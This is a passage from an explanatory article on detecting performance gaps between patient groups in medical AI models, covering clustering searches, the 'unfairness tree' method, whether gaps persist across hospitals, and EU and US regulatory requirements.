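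A model can perform poorly on groups that don't match any recorded category. Bissoto and colleagues searched for such groups with a clustering algorithm, which puts similar images together. They gave the algorithm the heart model's predictions and a separate, general-purpose AI model's description of each image. The algorithm found 15 groups, and the heart model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across them. Across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, race and type of X-ray, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

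Many of the 15 groups were characterised by the angle of the X-ray and by medical devices, and less by sex and ethnicity. One poorly performing group was associated with pacemakers. The researchers could not explain every difference. For example, the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in another with a similar profile.

The results vary widely partly because the algorithm used the heart model's own predictions, so it could group patients with high predicted risks together. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model flagged almost everyone, which gave it a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. This was also the only group with a significantly different AUROC. The search is useful for finding images that a specialist should examine, but the size of the gaps it finds can't be compared directly with that of gaps between men and women.

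Neher and Wolfson developed the "unfairness tree", a four-step method that uses recorded characteristics to describe groups for which a model performs poorly, such as women over 70 with low blood pressure.

1. For each characteristic, such as age, put the patients in order.
2. At each possible cut-off, compare the share of all observed deaths that occurred below it with the share of all predicted deaths below it. The largest difference is the characteristic's score.
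3. Shuffle the pairs of outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times to see how large a score chance would produce.
4. Choose the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a difference, split the patients at the cut-off with the largest difference, and repeat the process in both parts until no significant difference remains or the tree reaches its size limit.

In symbols, if $y_i$ is patient $i$'s outcome, $\hat s_i$ the predicted risk and $z_i$ the characteristic, the score is

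$$T = \max_z \left|\frac{\sum_{i:\,z_i \le z} y_i}{\sum_i y_i} - \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_i \le z} \hat s_i}{\sum_i \hat s_i}\right|.$$

If patients under 60 account for 30% of actual deaths but only 20% of predicted deaths, the difference at age 60 is 0.10. The test compares shares, so it cannot detect a model that underestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion.

The method can also correct for the effects of treatment. If doctors treat patients with high predicted risks and the treatment works, fewer of them die, and the model seems to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened without treatment and use those estimates as the outcomes. In simulations, the method rarely found differences where none existed. In six models of death after a heart attack, it repeatedly found differences associated with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity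 of heart failure.

The tree produces groups that a hospital can easily identify, but it can't find a failure linked to something nobody recorded. Clustering can, but someone then has to work out what the patients in a cluster have in common.

### Whether a smaller gap survives at another hospital

Yang and colleagues tested their Boston models on five other chest X-ray collections. Models with a higher overall AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but models with small gaps between groups in Boston did not keep them as reliably. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. Five of the correlations were negative, and three were positive but below 0.5. The correlation was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, and −0.50 for gaps between groups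 defined by both sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung.

A gap changes when moving to a new hospital affects one group's error rate more than another's. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding". At Stanford, the share of ill patients it wrongly cleared was almost the same for women and men. In Boston, this share rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap became

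$$0.1 + 3.9 - 0.8 = 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

The model had become worse for both sexes. Removing the last 0.1 points of the gap at Stanford would have prevented hardly any of the gap in Boston.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital was therefore not the best way to get a small gap at other hospitals. Across 42 comparisons, Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps on average by choosing models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographic groups. They considered only models with an overall AUROC close to that of the best ERM model. This rule can help when a developer has no data from the new hospital, but it is unsuitable when sex or age affects the risk of disease and the model needs that information.

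A hospital with its own labelled data can test the model directly. Without labels, it may still estimate performance for some tasks. Ferrante and Echeveste describe a method for models that outline organs. It trains a second model on one new image and the first model's outline of it, then tests the second model on older images with correct outlines. If the second model does badly, the outline it learned from was probably poor. Comparing these results between patient groups can reveal a gap before experts have labelled any of the new images.

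Yang and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor a model, along with patients' health outcomes, after a hospital starts using it. Even if the model's error rates are equal across groups, the groups may not benefit equally, since doctors may respond differently to the same prediction.

### What the law requires

None of the main European and American rules sets a maximum performance gap between patient groups. The requirements below come from texts issued in 2024 and 2025 and may have changed since.

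The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices, to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also check the data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. These requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission later proposed a delay. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law leaves open how developers should detect bias and how much effort is enough.

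In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act bans hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal funding from discriminating through patient care decision support tools. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A chest X-ray model that receives only the image may fall outside the duty to identify tools, but the ban still applies.

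In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of AI medical devices report performance for relevant subgroups. In 2023, Yang and colleagues noted that companies assess the safety and effectiveness of their own models, and that the FDA's process does not require outside testing. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported on age groups.
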